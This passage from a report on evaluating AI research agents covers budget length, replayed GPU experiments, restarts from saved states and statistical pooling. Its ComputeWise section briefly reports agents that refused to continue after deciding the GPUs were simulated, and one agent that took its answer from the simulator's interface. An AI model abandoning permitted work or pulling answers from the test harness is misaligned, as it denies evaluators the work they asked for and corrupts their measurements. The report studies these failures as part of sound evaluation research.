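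The budget also affects the measured rate of progress. With shorter budgets, TasteVal's compute multiplier takes longer to double. Its performance multiplier, which compares only final scores, doubles faster, every 10.5 months with a 5-hour budget compared with 14.6 months with a 40-hour one. A short budget may favour agents that start quickly over agents that keep improving, and Claude Fable 5.1 improved late in a run about twice as often as GPT-5. The agents were working under a 40-hour budget and might have chosen different experiments from the start if given only 10 hours, so cutting their runs short doesn't show exactly how new short runs would turn out.

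If costs fall in proportion to GPU time, four 10-hour runs cost as much as one 40-hour run. But if the gap between two agents is half as large at 10 hours as at 40 and the run-to-run spread is the same, detecting it takes four times as many runs, so the shorter runs save nothing (own calculation). Before choosing the shorter budget, an evaluator could use a few full runs to compare the gap and spread at 10 and 40 hours.

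### Replaying recorded experiments

When GPU time is the main cost, an evaluator can replace new experiments with recordings of old ones. Pakhomov and colleagues built ComputeWise around a simulated GPU that does this. The agent writes and starts its scripts as usual, and ordinary steps such as loading data actually run. When a script requests GPU work, the simulator looks for a recorded job with the same code and settings. If it finds one, the script waits as long as the original job took and then receives the original results, so replay saves GPU costs but not time.

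The recordings fix the right answer in advance, so the benchmark measures how long an agent takes to reach it. In one task, the agent must find which of eight ways of managing a language model's memory lose no more than 2 points of accuracy on any test. An agent that drops a method after its first clear failure can skip many long evaluations.

The earlier figure of 52 percent of GPU time spent on necessary work comes from 148 runs on nine tasks. Of the 125 runs with a supported answer, about a quarter took at least twice as long as a careful schedule would have. Telling agents to keep every GPU busy did not solve the problem because it led them to run more unnecessary jobs. A better solution was a scaffold in which the agent first writes down what each job is for and a program then starts and stops the jobs. It removed more than 80 percent of the extra time across five models. The scaffold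 would make runs cheaper but would also change the agents being compared.

Pakhomov and colleagues kept only tasks on which agents wasted time even after simple fixes, so the 52 percent is not an estimate for research in general. They dropped twelve of 28 realistic designs because agents wasted too little time on them.

Replay also removes some of the noise from a comparison, because two agents that run the same recorded job get the same result. Any remaining variation in how they use those results comes mainly from the agents. Three runs by Claude Opus 5.5 on one task trained the same 16 models and reached supported answers, but the fastest took 1.74 hours and the slowest 3.68. But every run also repeats any luck in the original recordings, so if a poor method once got a lucky score, more replays won't average it out.

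If an agent tries something that was not recorded, the simulator either rejects it or runs it on an ordinary processor, which is usually far too slow for training. Replay can therefore test which of the available experiments an agent runs, continues or drops, but not whether it can invent a better one. Pakhomov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test experiments invented during a search.

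The simulation can also affect the agents' behaviour. In three of 150 runs without added help, the agent concluded that the GPUs were simulated and refused to continue, and in another it took its answer from the simulator's interface. The simulator's timing was sometimes inaccurate. Two small jobs sharing a real GPU each kept 82 to 89 percent of their normal speed, but only 50 percent in the simulator. Correcting for this on one task reduced GPT-6 Astra's typical time from 1.29 to 1.14 times that of the comparison schedule, which would have put it below the researchers' threshold for waste.

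### Restarting from a shared beginning

An evaluator can save the state of a run partway through and have several agents continue from there. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *CUA-Recovery* with agents that operate desktop software. They located the first decisive mistake in each of 619 failed runs, then rebuilt the computer's state by repeating the recorded actions up to a point 0 to 25 steps after the mistake. A new agent received the earlier history as if it were its own and had to finish the task, with no warning that something had gone wrong.

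Restarting a run partway through by repeating its earlier actions works only if the same actions always lead to the same state, so Hu and colleagues had to disable automatic updates and notifications. A research agent's training jobs would not repeat exactly, but the evaluator could copy the files and trained models instead of repeating the work. Restarting a 40-hour run at hour 30 would then use only ten more GPU hours.

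Starting runs from a shared point can also greatly reduce the spread. In the two-peaked example, restarting every run after the agent has chosen the good direction reduces the standard deviation from 15.8 to 5 points. Detecting a 6-point difference in execution then takes about 11 runs per agent instead of 110 (own calculation). But these restarted runs can't detect an advantage that comes from picking the good direction more often, so a study of prioritization has to restart runs before the choice being studied.

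An agent's performance after a restart can also differ greatly from its performance on a whole task. Kimi K3 solved 66.9 percent of the tasks in a related benchmark from a clean start, but detected at most 18.5 percent of the mistakes it inherited from its own failed runs. An agent may also do well from a single saved state because that state happens to suit its habits, so a general comparison needs many starting points.

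### Pooling results across tasks

With six runs of each agent on a task, the observed gap on that task is imprecise. A hierarchical model improves the estimate by assuming that the gaps on different tasks come from a common distribution. It pulls each task's result toward the average of all tasks, a step that statisticians call partial pooling. The weight on the task's own result is

weight = τ² / (τ² + 2σ²/R)

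Here τ is how much the true gap varies from task to task, σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and R is the number of runs per agent on the task. With the earlier values of τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.6 in log units, six runs per agent give a weight of 0.68. If one agent is 3 times as efficient as the other on a task but only 1.4 times on average, the pooled estimate for that task is about 2.3. With a single run of each agent, the weight falls to 0.26 and the estimate to 1.7 (own calculations).

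For a single task, pooling can add as much information as several extra runs. In this example, six runs with pooling are as informative as nine without it, and one is as informative as almost four. But if every task has the same number of runs, pooling doesn't change the average gap across tasks or its standard error of 0.215 (own calculations), so it doesn't reduce the number of tasks needed to show that one agent is better overall.

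In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) provide software for this kind of analysis, developed at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The software is Bayesian, so the evaluator states in advance which values are plausible and the data then narrow the range. They recommend it for evaluations with fewer than 20 results each, and for data in which some tasks have more runs than others.

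UK AISI's *HiBayES* page describes a test comparing two language models across several subjects, in which the estimated differences were similar to those from ordinary t-tests. The main benefit was more detail about the uncertainty. Another test used GAIA, where agents solved some tasks every time and others never. A statistical model that allowed for extra variation in success rates fitted those data better than a simpler one, so the evaluator has to check the fit before trusting the result.

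Prior assumptions matter most when there is little data. Eight tasks give little information about how much the gap varies between tasks, so the evaluator's assumption about τ partly determines the width of the interval. Earlier comparisons can supply a better value for τ. If they had established the standard error exactly, an interval based on eight tasks would be about 17 percent narrower, because the evaluator could use the normal distribution instead of the t distribution (own calculation). The narrower interval would be misleading if the gap varied more between tasks for the new agents than for the old ones.

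### Pooling results across models

A trend across many models can be more certain than any single model's score, because a weak human baseline on one task raises all the multipliers but hardly changes the slope of the trend. This makes the acceleration since December 2025 one of TasteVal's clearest results. When Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis with different reference runs, sets of models and ways of fitting the trend, the median doubling time stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months. Even without the two newest models, 82 percent of their resamples showed a change in the trend.

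The new rate of growth is much less certain. Its 95 percent interval is 1.7 to 5.0 months per doubling, so the multiplier would grow about 130-fold in a year at the fast end and about fivefold at the slow end (own calculation). The 17 models are therefore enough to show that progress on TasteVal has accelerated, but not to predict the multiplier a year from now.
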